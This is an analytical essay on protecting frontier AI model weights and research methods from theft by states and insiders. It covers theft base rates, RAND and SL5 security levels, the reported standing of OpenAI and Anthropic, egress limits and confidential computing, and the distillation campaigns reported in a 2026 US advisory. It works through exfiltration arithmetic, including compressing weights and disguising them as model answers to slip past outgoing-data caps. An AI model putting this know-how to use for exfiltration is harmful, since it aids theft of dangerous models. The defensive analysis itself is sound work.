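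There is also no known theft of the keys that secure the internet's central address directory, but they have been in service only since 2010. Sixteen years without a theft give an upper bound of 0.19 thefts per year, almost the same as the bound for 15 developer-years of frontier AI. Most of our confidence in these keys comes from how their owners handle them. The owners keep the keys in offline, tamper-resistant devices at two sites and use them a few times a year in front of witnesses.

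Attackers have succeeded in using other important keys. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that certified the identity of websites, and issued themselves hundreds of false certificates. DigiNotar noticed but kept quiet for weeks. In 2023, hackers linked to China used one of Microsoft's signing keys to read the email of US officials. The State Department noticed the intrusion, and an official review in 2024 found that Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

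Both lists suffer from selection bias. The pessimists' list includes only failures that were spectacular and exposed. Nobody writes a history of the many secrets that rivals tried and failed to steal, so we cannot tell what share of attempted thefts succeed. On the optimists' list, a secret counts as safe until its theft becomes known, so some of today's successes may be undiscovered failures. The list also tends to include secrets that were easy to protect, such as small keys that are rarely used.

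Even with better statistics, it would be unclear which past cases resemble weights. States have guarded nuclear weapons very well but the designs poorly. Weights are like the designs in that an intruder can copy them and leave the original in place, but the file is much larger than a set of drawings and so harder to take out unnoticed. Unlike root keys, weights have to be on many connected machines that answer requests all day. The historical cases therefore give little reason to think weights can stay safe for long, but they don't show that every secret of this kind gets out.

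### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

In early December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below RAND's SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. SL3 is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, so a company at that level should expect that a determined state could steal its weights.

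Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, agreed with this assessment on the record. Gupta quotes her in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* as saying the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, said that AI companies could do much more and that the government should require them to.

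The rating is hard to judge because the assessments are not public, and "just below" SL3 could describe a company that lacks one minor measure or one that lacks a crucial one. Rosen is also research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which argues for closer government involvement. But neither company appears to have claimed a higher level in response. According to the Greek news site Newsit, OpenAI told the newspaper that model security was a core priority and that it had many layers of protection and used AI in them. Anthropic said it had invested heavily in protecting its weights but needed to invest more to withstand advanced state attacks, and it called for cooperation between companies and governments.

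Anthropic had already said much the same in August, in the appendix on weight security in its *Risk Report* (2026). The security blog rud.is summarizes the appendix in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic says its ASL-3 protections are meant to stop criminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states with newly discovered chains of flaws, and Anthropic believes that no frontier developer can yet do so.

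ASL-3 is a less demanding standard than RAND's SL3, despite the similar names. A May 2025 update to Anthropic's policy put "sophisticated insiders" out of scope, whom the policy defined as anyone who has standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. This excludes the people best placed to steal the weights, such as the 50 employees in Nevo's example. RAND's SL3 is supposed to protect against insiders too. Anthropic may well have controls that would hinder them, but it does not claim those controls are sufficient.

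Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems, requires two people to approve access to weights, and allows only approved programs to run. Staff with powerful cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour. The August report lists ten controls, including these. Its public version leaves out caveats about six of them without saying which six, so an outsider cannot tell whether, for example, the limit on outgoing data covers every machine that holds a copy of the weights.

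OpenAI's main published security commitment is its Preparedness Framework, which requires stronger security for models that reach the High or Critical capability levels. The framework lists the kinds of controls OpenAI expects to use but does not commit the company to a RAND security level. OpenAI now has a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. If the reported rating is right, the company's protections for that model may not stop the states that most want to obtain it.

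Bengio and colleagues found that some other developers had made no public security commitments. They also point out that private companies lack the government's classified information about what foreign agencies can do, so a company may not know which attacks it needs to prepare for.

RAND estimated that an amateur would have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a typical company's machine-learning software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80 per cent chance. A company can therefore be well protected against most attackers and still be an easy target for the few that could make the most of a stolen model.

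### Is there a trend, or only a level?

The December rating describes one moment, and we would need at least two ratings made by the same method to see a trend. Earlier evidence is less exact but suggests that the companies' defences have improved. In 2022, Anthropic's security team was two people working part time. In May 2024, RAND listed the measures that frontier developers should take first, including keeping copies of the weights on fewer systems, giving fewer people access and running programmes against insider threats. It reported that none was widely used, although all were feasible within a year. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, introduced in 2025, included limits on outgoing data and approval by two people.

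Developers' security can improve while the theft rate rises, because attackers have improved too. RAND defines its levels by the attackers they stop, so a company that stayed at SL3 from one year to the next would have kept pace with criminal groups. If the developers were clearly below SL3 in 2024, even the critical report of December 2026 could mean that they were catching up with criminals. But nobody has published a comparable rating for 2024. It is also unclear whether the assessors accounted for what criminals can now do with AI or used RAND's 2024 list of measures.

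Anthropic expects defence to get harder and gives three reasons in its August report. First, developers are adding computing power from many providers, some with weaker security than others, which increases the attack surface. Second, models are becoming more capable faster than defences mature, which is essentially premise 4. Third, in a less familiar version of premise 2, stealing the weights is becoming relatively more attractive because developers are closing off other ways to obtain a model's abilities, by checking customers' identities more strictly and making distillation harder.

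Anthropic knows more about its own defences than any outside critic, and it has little to gain commercially from telling customers that those defences may fall behind. Its view is therefore some of the better evidence for premise 4, though a company asking for government help has some reason to stress the difficulty. Anthropic also gives no figures for any of the three trends. The first would be the easiest to check, because a developer could publish each year how many sites and providers hold copies of its weights and how many people can read the weights. If those numbers fell, the attack surface for weights could be shrinking even as the company's total computing power grew.

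## Can weights be protected by design, and how soon?

The strongest argument against the view that defence must eventually fail is that some defences don't depend on finding flaws before attackers do. For example, a cable that carries at most a million bits per second limits a skilled intruder as much as an unskilled one. If developers could protect weights mainly with limits like this, attackers could keep getting more skilled without the theft rate rising much.

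### Weights in a vault

Brundage bases his answer to the security doomers on the size of the weights. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a few terabytes, while the text people want from it is tiny by comparison. Almost all uses of a model, including most research inside AI companies, can go through an interface that doesn't give users access to the weights. A data centre could therefore let questions in and answers out while making it very hard to remove terabytes. He compares this to a deep vault with a few well-understood channels for legitimate traffic. He doesn't think such a system would be easy to build, but writes that he has "yet to see an argument as to why it's impossible".

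In his sketch, weights leave a data centre only if several parties approve. Hardware and software at both ends of every cable let through permitted types of message, up to a daily limit, and anything else triggers a review. Guards protect the building, and nobody gets near the chips without several people watching. Well-funded testers repeatedly try to break in. A developer could tighten these rules for its most sensitive models and relax them for the rest.

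Brundage wants stealing the weights to cost much more than recreating them. This gets harder to achieve as training costs rise. If a model would cost several billion dollars to recreate, its defences would have to withstand larger operations than the $1 billion efforts in RAND's top attacker grade. Brundage limits the argument to weights because he suspects that protecting most algorithmic secrets would be too costly.

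### How long would it take to copy the weights out?

The vault depends heavily on an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave in a given time. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only ten gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than ten gigabytes over the network, whatever method they used.

The time needed to steal a file is its size divided by the rate at which the thief can send it. A two-terabyte file is 16 trillion bits. If a thief can send 1 megabit per second without anyone questioning the traffic, the theft takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. At 100 megabits per second, it takes less than two days.

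| Size of the file | At 10 kilobits per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 terabytes | 203 years | 2 years | 7 days |
| 2 terabytes | 51 years | 185 days | 1.9 days |
| 200 gigabytes (2 terabytes compressed tenfold) | 5 years | 19 days | 4.4 hours |
| 80 gigabytes (a small model) | 2 years | 7 days | 1.8 hours |

A slow theft can still succeed, but it gives the defender more time to notice. Suppose the developer's monitoring has a 2 per cent chance each day of catching the thief. The chance of finishing unnoticed is 96 per cent for a theft that takes two days, 69 per cent for one that takes 19 days and only 2 per cent for one that takes 185 days. The model also loses value while the theft continues. Open-weight models are only months behind, so a thief who needed six months might finish at about the time anyone could download a similar model.

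The calculation covers only unexplained traffic, but a popular service also sends out a great deal of legitimate traffic. A data centre that produced 100 billion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, would send out 37 megabits per second, or two terabytes every five days. An intruder who controlled the servers might be able to disguise pieces of the weights as answers, and a cap set high enough for the real answers would then do little to slow the theft.

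Defenders can respond by compressing the data centre's answers and setting a tighter cap, since text compresses much better than weights do, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out. If the text in this example shrank tenfold, the legitimate traffic would need only 3.7 megabits per second, and a thief who used all of that capacity would need 50 days to take two terabytes.

The paper also suggests putting a weaker model between the strongest one and the outside world. The weaker model writes the full text and asks the stronger one questions, and the cap applies to the stronger model's short replies. If each exchange released ten bits and the weaker model asked a million questions a day, stealing two terabytes through this channel would take more than 4,000 years. However, users get text written by the weaker model, with only limited help from the stronger one. The weaker model's own weights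 also have a looser limit protecting them.

### What weakens an egress limit?

Thieves can compress weights further than the companies that run them do, because a thief needs to decompress the file only once and can accept a slow process, while a company needs its compressed model to answer quickly. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) shows that allowing slow decompression makes much smaller files possible, and that the thief can restore performance with some further training, which costs far less than training a model from scratch. RAND's advice that defenders assume tenfold compression may therefore be too optimistic.

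How long a theft takes therefore still depends partly on the attacker's skill. A developer that set its cap for a two-terabyte file might expect a theft to take 185 days, but a thief with good compression would need 19 or fewer. As compression methods improve, the same cap gives less protection. The developer can lower the cap in response, but only as far as its legitimate traffic allows.

Models could also get smaller. Dean expects frontier weights to grow from four terabytes in December 2025 to ten in April 2027, then shrink to five by the end of 2027 as AI-run research makes models more efficient. A developer might also keep copies of the weights in several places. If ten data centres each leaked 1 megabit per second, a thief inside all ten could take a tenth of the file from each and finish in 19 days. Anthropic's growing number of computing providers could worsen this problem.

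The cap doesn't stop someone from carrying a storage device out of the building, and it doesn't prevent distillation, which uses the answers that the cap is meant to let through. It also wouldn't stop someone from sending out a one-kilobyte description of a new training method, which would cross a 1-megabit link in less than a hundredth of a second.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* also reviews several defences and singles out forensic watermarking as particularly appealing. The developer hides a pattern in the weights that would identify a stolen copy. This wouldn't prevent a theft, but it could help expose one if investigators obtained the file.

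### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to prevent an intruder from reading the weights at all, whereas an egress limit slows an intruder who can already read them. The chip runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that neither the rest of the computer nor someone with full administrator rights can inspect.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the main steps. The weights arrive encrypted. The sealed area then produces a cryptographic proof of which software it is running, a step called attestation. A separate service checks the proof and releases the decryption key only if the software is an approved version. The model still uses unencrypted weights inside the sealed area, as Irregular explains, but an attacker who controls the surrounding computer should see only encrypted data.

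This would remove one of the main reasons weights are exposed in use. But NVIDIA says the protection doesn't cover flaws in the application, or the security of networks and storage outside the sealed area. If an approved program has a bug that reveals the weights, the proof will still be valid and the chip will run the program. An attacker might also combine several approved operations, each harmless on its own, into a sequence that leaks data.

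Brundage wrote in 2025 that, by all accounts he had heard, the technology's available features did not yet scale to the weights of production models, and that nobody had tested them enough to be confident that they would stop serious attackers. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, still found important gaps. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on a separate processor in the host computer, and manufacturers' security claims generally don't cover physical attacks. These gaps matter most against a state that can get someone into the building.

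### Hardware that holds the weights

A more ambitious idea is a device that stores the weights and runs the model but has no function for exporting the weights. Banks and certificate authorities already keep cryptographic keys in similar devices, called hardware security modules. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* compares these modules to the security chip in a modern phone, which can protect its secrets even when an attacker controls the rest of the phone.

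A device that protects weights would be harder to build than one that protects cryptographic keys. A key is a few dozen bytes long, and the device that holds it performs a small, fixed set of operations. A device for weights would have to hold terabytes and compute with them at full speed, probably across many connected chips. Every link between those chips would need encryption, and every place where the weights appear unencrypted would need protection against tampering. An attacker who altered the chips at the factory could bypass these protections, so the developer would also have to trust the manufacturer.

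The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing fourth, a tamper-proof weight module eighth, and formal verification of security properties ninth among the field's most important priorities. The rankings show that these experts think the hardware would be valuable, but they weren't estimating how likely it is to be ready in time.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

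In August 2026, RAND proposed a purpose-built facility called a secure inference data centre. Inference means running a model that has already finished training. The design is meant to reach SL5, and combines three main features:

- **Partitioning** divides the facility into separate compartments, so that breaking into one does not give access to the rest.
- **Data diodes** are links that can physically carry data in only one direction.
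- **Formally verified protocols** control what passes between compartments.

The designers also leave out every feature the facility doesn't need, so attackers have less to exploit and the remaining parts are easier to verify. With ordinary patching, by contrast, defenders keep looking for mistakes in software that was never designed to be verified.

The outgoing link is a weak point. A data diode can stop an intruder from sending commands in through it, but the model's answers have to leave that way, and the weights could too. The design therefore still needs tight control over what goes out and how much. Another weakness is that formal verification cannot show that a supplier built a chip as designed or that a technician is loyal.

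RAND says that organizations could build such a centre today with proven technologies. But it also recommends that they begin detailed design and prototyping, so its claim is about the components, not a finished facility that has withstood an attack. RAND accepts that the centre's limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access would make it unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

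### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, has the broader aim of enabling frontier developers to build and use models at SL5. Its first draft standard is dated March 2026. The contributors it thanks include senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, although they don't necessarily endorse the whole document.

The standard requires all work on protected models to take place on a network with no connection to the outside world. The network contains smaller "weight enclaves", the only places where anyone can use the weights directly. Each enclave stays within one building and runs only software that the developer has tested and signed. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and this limit should hold even if every other measure fails and nobody notices the attack.

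Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap works only if the model is "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". To limit outputs, they suggest keeping data-heavy work inside the enclave and removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave. A strong model could also send out only the outline of an experiment for weaker models outside the enclave to carry out. The draft doesn't yet say how low the cap should be.

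The attackers behind Stuxnet got malicious software into Iran's Natanz plant even though its network was isolated and Iran had gone to great lengths to secure it. They only needed to get a small program in to sabotage the plant. A weight thief also has to get terabytes out, so an isolated network with a strict cap on outgoing data should resist theft better than Natanz resisted sabotage.

Vetting staff is a harder problem. The standard requires the strictest vetting for anyone who enters the most sensitive areas unescorted, and two people must be present. But Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help. They also let the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify its buildings, but question how much assurance that gives. Other open problems include screening incoming data for hidden attacks,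 which they think today's methods can't do well enough to stop sophisticated adversaries.

### Is it easier to protect a finished model than one in training?

The vault argument is strongest for a finished model, because its weights stay the same, its software can stay mostly the same, and it exchanges fairly small amounts of text with users. The developer can therefore define normal traffic in advance and block everything else.

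Training and research have few of these advantages. Researchers constantly change the code, bring in huge amounts of outside data and need to see detailed results. Those who study a model's internal workings may want to export large records of its activity, which could reveal a lot about the weights. Waiting for approval before each experiment would slow everyone down. Existing security standards offer little help, because the ones data centres use most were not designed for AI training, according to FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*.

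Training across several sites conflicts with an egress limit because the sites have to exchange weight updates, which can be as large as the model itself. Exchanging a two-terabyte update once a day would require a link of about 185 megabits per second, enough for a thief to remove a model of that size in a day. The SL5 Standard would require staff to carry transfers this large between enclaves on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make distributed training infeasible, or at least very different from current practice.

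A developer could concentrate its training at one site, but would then need enough power and chips there. It could also train under weaker security and move only the finished model into a vault, but a patient attacker could steal the weights before the move.

The SL5 Standard is written mainly for a developer that uses AI to do most of its research, so that the model is worth more inside the company than as a public service. Such a developer might accept a network with no outside connections. A developer that earns its income from millions of customers would have to keep its best model off the market or serve it under weaker protection. So designs that could keep the theft rate low exist on paper, but the strictest ones rule out the ways companies currently make most of their money.

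### How long would SL5 take?

A design can only protect models that developers build after it is ready. Estimates of how long the design work will take range from one year to about five, partly because they describe different things.

The longest estimate comes from *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a February 2024 talk. The speaker said RAND's work suggested that some of the necessary research might take as long as five years, but admitted not knowing enough to judge whether this was right. The speaker also guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's total budget. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, a leader of the SL5 Task Force hoped to give US developers the option of SL5 within three years. In its draft standard, the Task Force now aims to do this by 2028 or 2029, and wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

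Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort over two to three years. The United States would first build small pilot facilities that run finished models but don't do the main training. Full-scale centres, costing tens of billions of dollars, would follow. The government would own them and run them with industry. Like the Task Force, Nevo wants to create the option of SL5 without requiring anyone to use it immediately, so that preparing for it wouldn't have to slow AI development. Nevo writes that even if national security depended on it tomorrow, the country would be "years away" from being able to protect AI systems against hostile states.

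| Estimate | Made in | What would be ready | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* | February 2024 | Research needed for SL5 | Possibly not until 2029 |
| Dean | April 2025 | SL5 for weights, starting from SL3 | 12 months into a top-priority government effort |
| *Security* | May 2025 | The option of SL5 | By mid-2028 |
| Nevo | Undated | The option of SL5 | After a sprint of two to three years |
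| Thiergart and colleagues | March 2026 | The option of SL5 | 2028 or 2029, then up to six months to activate it |
| RAND | August 2026 | A secure centre for finished models | Organizations could start building now |

The shortest estimates cover either a narrower task or a much larger effort. Money alone may not speed up every part of the work, because chip makers need years to add security features. Developers therefore have to influence chip makers' plans long before they need the chips. Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI told TIME that the United States could end up with dozens of data centres that are "essentially stranded assets", because nobody can upgrade them to the required security. His report found that many critical components come mostly or only from China, and that many have waiting lists of several years.

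Official standards are also at an early stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from NIST, the US government's standards agency, identifies threats and gaps and gives basic recommendations.

Competition is another obstacle. Brundage notes that if a security measure halved a company's pace, the company could not adopt it while its rivals carried on as before. He therefore wants governments to pay for shared research and companies to publish what they learn. The vault argument shows that strong protection may be possible, but it doesn't give any company a reason to be the first to adopt it.

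A delay of a year or two could matter a great deal, because even an excellent design that arrives in 2029 might do little to protect the models of 2027. Suppose a determined state steals weights at a rate of 0.62 per year from a developer that has not yet reached SL5, which is twice the rate implied by the top level in Dean's forecast. The weights would have a 54 per cent chance of surviving until SL5 is ready if that takes one year, and a 21 per cent chance if it takes two and a half. The rate is invented, but any high rate would lead to a similar conclusion.

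### AI 2027's forecast

The table gives predictions by date from Dean's security forecast for AI 2027, covering the leading US company's security and the hacking ability of China's best AI. The hacking horizon is the length of task the AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a team of five top experts.

| Date | US security level for weights | Size of frontier weights | Hacking horizon of China's best AI |
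|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2 | 4 terabytes | 12 minutes |
| December 2026 | 3 | 8 terabytes | 2 hours |
| April 2027 | 3 | 10 terabytes | 10 hours |
| August 2027 | 4 | 8 terabytes | 100 hours |
| December 2027 | 5 | 5 terabytes | 4,000 hours |

In the scenario, China steals the most advanced American model in early 2027. The US government finds out within a month and helps the company improve its security. The company reaches SL5 for weights late in the year, about 12 months after it began moving up from SL3.

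The chance of successful defence therefore falls and then recovers, even though the company's security never gets worse. It falls because China tries much harder once the model becomes valuable enough. It recovers even though China's hacking horizon grows 2,000-fold during 2027, so the forecast is that defence can outpace even extremely fast growth in attack. The recovery depends on both vault-like design and the American company's AI, which is much better than the attacker's and has a horizon of 200,000 hours by December 2027. A developer without that advantage might not recover in the same way, and the recovery would not return the model that China had already taken.

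### What did the security professionals think?

Dean drew on two anonymous polls. The first was the November 2024 workshop poll in Berkeley, which 27 of the 30 participants answered. Besides the question about theft before 2030, it asked about two statements on SL5:

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI company will achieve SL5 for its weights unless the law requires or strongly encourages it and the US government helps | 17 | 5 | 5 |
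| If the government made AI security its top defence priority within six years, with a budget above $100 billion, a frontier developer could reach SL5 in under six months | 6 | 6 | 15 |

The second poll had ten participants and took place on Zoom on 23 January 2025. On average, they gave these probabilities:

- 41.5 per cent that a computing cluster about the size of OpenAI's Stargate project would meet SL5 before 2028.
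- 46.9 per cent that the US government would learn within a month if a state stole frontier weights in 2027.
- 32.8 per cent that, if the government found out that China had stolen a model with a perfect score on the hacking test Cybench, it would urgently raise security to SL5 within six months.
- 51 per cent that a US government project with 200 top researchers would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if it chose them to avoid this.

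Multiplying the second and third figures gives about a 15 per cent chance that the government would discover a theft within a month and then reach SL5 within six months. This is only a rough estimate, because the two questions described slightly different thefts. The 51 per cent figure is also a reason for caution about vault designs, because a spy with legitimate access would already be inside.

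AI 2027 is more optimistic than these answers. Dean raised the chances of quick discovery and of SL5 by the end of 2027 because the scenario assumes faster AI progress and more government involvement. Dean also allowed 12 months for the move to SL5, while the poll had asked about six. These adjustments are reasonable for a story about rapid progress, but they mean the polls don't directly support the scenario's dates. The polls also had few participants, who had chosen to attend events about AI security and may have been more worried than other specialists.

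### How does the forecast compare with late 2026?

The forecast of security levels looks fairly accurate so far. In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stated that no company met SL3, and Dean expected the leading US company to reach that level for weights by December 2026. The *Financial Times* report that month put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The match is approximate because nobody has measured whether either company meets Dean's 95 per cent standard.

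RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, lists 262 controls for reaching SL3 and says organizations could introduce them in six to 12 months. A company that started when the list came out would finish between February and August 2027, though one that already had many of the controls could finish sooner.

AI's hacking ability may be ahead of forecast. Dean expected the best American AI to have a horizon of five hours for a team of five experts, or 25 hours of work in total, by December 2026. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was succeeding in most attempts at The Last Ones, a network attack that would take one expert about 20 hours. The network was undefended, so this is weak evidence about real operations. But if attack is ahead of forecast and defence is only on schedule, the dangerous period could be worse than the scenario suggests.

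The forecast's most important predictions, a theft in early 2027 and SL5 by the end of that year, are still untested. Reaching SL5 by then looks doubtful, because the people writing the SL5 Standard are aiming for 2028 or 2029. Outsiders may have trouble checking whether a theft has happened, since the polled professionals gave even the US government only about an even chance of noticing such a theft within a month.

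## How long must weights and secrets be kept?

Whether a defence that arrives in 2028 or 2029 is too late depends partly on how long each model's weights are worth protecting. If anyone could build an equivalent model four months after the original, a thief who stole the weights after that would gain almost nothing.

Over a period that short, a changing theft rate makes little difference. Again starting from 0.31 thefts per year, the weights have a 90 per cent chance of not being stolen within four months if the rate stays constant, 89 per cent if it doubles every year and 91 per cent if it halves every year. Over two years, the same three cases gave 54, 26 and 72 per cent.

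But a developer that wants to stay ahead has to protect one new model after another, and each faces the theft rate at the time it is finished. If the rate doubles every year, a model finished two years from now would have a 63 per cent chance of getting through its four months without being stolen, and one finished in four years would have a 16 per cent chance. The period also starts as soon as the weights exist, even if customers get access later. If a company used a model internally for six months and rivals matched it four months after release, the company would need to keep the weights secret for ten months.

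Some policies need secrecy for much longer. If a model could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus, it would be as dangerous in ten years as it is today. At a constant 0.31, the chance of keeping its weights for ten years is about 5 per cent. Better security alone can't stop the capability from spreading, because other people can build their own model. British government cryptographers worked out public-key encryption in the early 1970s and kept it secret, but American academics independently reinvented it within a few years and published it.

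A developer's exclusive hold on a capability therefore ends with theft or replication, whichever comes first. If others replicate the model after R years and the theft rate is a constant h, the hold lasts on average

(1 − exp(−hR)) / h

If h is 0.31 and replication happens after four months, the average is 3.8 months, so perfect security would add only about six days. If replication happens after five years, the average is about 2.6 years, and perfect security would nearly double it.

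### How quickly does a lead disappear?

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. This lag is at the short end of AISI's range for hacking ability.

These figures may overstate how fast a lead disappears by itself. US agencies accuse several companies of training their leading open-weight models on the answers of American models. If developers could stop this, the gap might widen. But the figures cover only published models, and a rival state could have a better one that it keeps secret.

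Capabilities would spread even without copying, because training gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training a program to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, an almost fourfold fall each year. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. The savings come partly from better algorithms and partly from hardware, since the computing power that a dollar buys for AI doubled about every two years.

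Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys better performance, so the biggest spenders move ahead again. The leader can therefore stay ahead indefinitely, even as others catch up to each capability it develops.

What secrecy can achieve depends on whether a model's relative or absolute capability matters. A company that sells the best model cares about its position relative to others, so last year's model soon stops mattering to it. A government worried about bioweapons cares about what a model can do in absolute terms, and the leader's next model doesn't make the old one less dangerous. Pilz and colleagues add that some uses have a performance ceiling. Near the ceiling, further improvements bring the leader little, and smaller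 developers catch up.

If the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls threefold each year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $12 million in four years and $1.4 million in six. This decline could slow as hardware approaches physical limits, and a small group would still need data and skilled engineers. But the group wouldn't need to train anything if a richer company had already published a similar model. For most criminals, the important date is when someone publishes the weights of such a model, which may be years before they could afford to train one.

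### More developers to rob

Cheaper training also makes theft easier, because more developers then hold a dangerous model. A thief needs to rob only one of them, and will look for the weakest. Suppose each developer has a 5 per cent chance per year of having a model with a given capability stolen, independently of the others. The chance that no such model is stolen in a year is 95 per cent with one developer, 77 per cent with five and 36 per cent with 20.

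The newcomers would probably also be easier to steal from than the leaders. A start-up that trains a biology model to discover drugs may follow every security law and still lack the money for an isolated data centre, or for staff who know how foreign spies work. Its managers may also see it as an ordinary business and resist months of delay. Government experts could work closely with a few companies, but not with dozens.

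On this view, the theft rate for a capability can rise even if no attacker improves and no developer's security gets worse. That would be a decline in the sense of claim (c), but it would differ from the usual account, in which hackers get better.

The effect is weaker for the most capable attackers. By the time 20 companies can train a model, a major state can train it too and has little reason to steal it. Only those who can't train models, such as terrorists and small criminal groups, would still want to steal it, and they are the least capable thieves. They could buy a copy from a better thief, though, and a stolen model that changes hands often enough is likely to become public.

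Developers don't all reach a capability at once, which gives governments some time. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest spenders to encounter dangerous capabilities first, and suggest that these developers use their stronger models to build defences before weaker models can do harm. They warn that this may not work in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence. Secrecy is then useful mainly for lengthening the time before others catch up. A government that wanted permanent control would also have to stop others from building the capability, perhaps through an agreement between major powers or control over advanced chips.

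### Why methods are harder to keep

A rival that steals algorithmic secrets can use them to speed up its own replication. In AI 2027's security forecast, Dean says that stealing about one kilobyte of ideas per month requires around a million times less bandwidth than stealing two terabytes of weights, but his figures give a factor of two billion.

Staff can also memorise a kilobyte. Dean thinks most of the roughly 1,000 employees with broad access could probably reproduce important methods from memory, so a rival can get those methods by hiring someone who knows them. Writing in April 2025, he suggests that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might have been enough to steal secrets at the time. He expected about 2,000 people at the leading US company to have access to important secrets during 2026, and up to 1 per cent of them (about 20 people) to be leaking to China.

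In Dean's scenario, AI takes over much of the research in 2027, and the company cuts the number of researchers to 200 and then to about 100. His poll gave a 51 per cent chance that at least one of 200 researchers is a spy or has been coerced. If everyone is equally and independently likely to be compromised, that implies a risk of about 0.36 per cent per person, and a 30 per cent chance of at least one compromised person among 100. Dean expects the company to reach the top security level for secrets only in 2028, after it reaches the top level for weights.

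RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights adds five insight security levels (ISLs) to RAND's existing security levels for weights. Each ISL adds measures to protect methods, on the assumption that the company already protects its weights suitably.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Private copies of AI models for internal tests; software that detects intruders on important devices |
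| ISL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments with lists of authorized people; no personal devices for research; monitoring of staff behaviour |
| ISL4 | Most standard state operations | Networks with no outside connection; shielded rooms; limits on travel and remote work |
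| ISL5 | Most top-priority state operations | Nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments; government-style vetting; living quarters on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think frontier developers can probably start on the first three levels now. The top two levels would change how a company works and might need government help. Buildings and vetted staff for ISL5 could take years to arrange.

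The study lists 44 attack vectors, including six added specifically for methods. These include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out in conversation and exploiting former employees. Some vectors seemed feasible even for amateurs because they rely on the defender's mistakes, such as exposed passwords or badly configured systems. The 20 participating experts were most worried about human intelligence gathering and about staff who say too much at conferences or parties.

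The main defence is compartmentalization, which means dividing knowledge so that no single insider can give away everything. It conflicts with how researchers work, since they often combine ideas from several areas. The experts broadly agreed that it was needed but disagreed about expensive physical measures such as soundproof rooms. Those from the intelligence world mostly considered such measures essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted them. These measures, like RAND's levels for weights, rest on untested judgement.

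How much of this is worthwhile depends on how soon a method would lose its value anyway, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call its shelf life. They think some methods give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. A product can shorten a method's shelf life by revealing that the idea works. Once a company sells a model that reasons at length before answering, rivals know this approach is worth trying, even if they don't know how the company did it.

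Methods soon become outdated, which limits the damage from a single leak, but a spy who stays in place can supply new ones every month. If the company discovers and removes the spy, the loss stops and the methods already stolen go out of date. The company can therefore recover from a theft of methods in a way it can't from a theft of weights.

### Can rivals copy a model through its answers?

Distillation bypasses weight security because a rival trains on the answers the developer sends out and doesn't need the weights. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency) and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says that since at least late 2024 the companies have taken "billions of tokens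 across millions of exchanges/requests" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge.

According to the advisory, the companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. They send requests through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide their origin, and switch routes when a provider blocks one. By mid-2026, Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning, as reported in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

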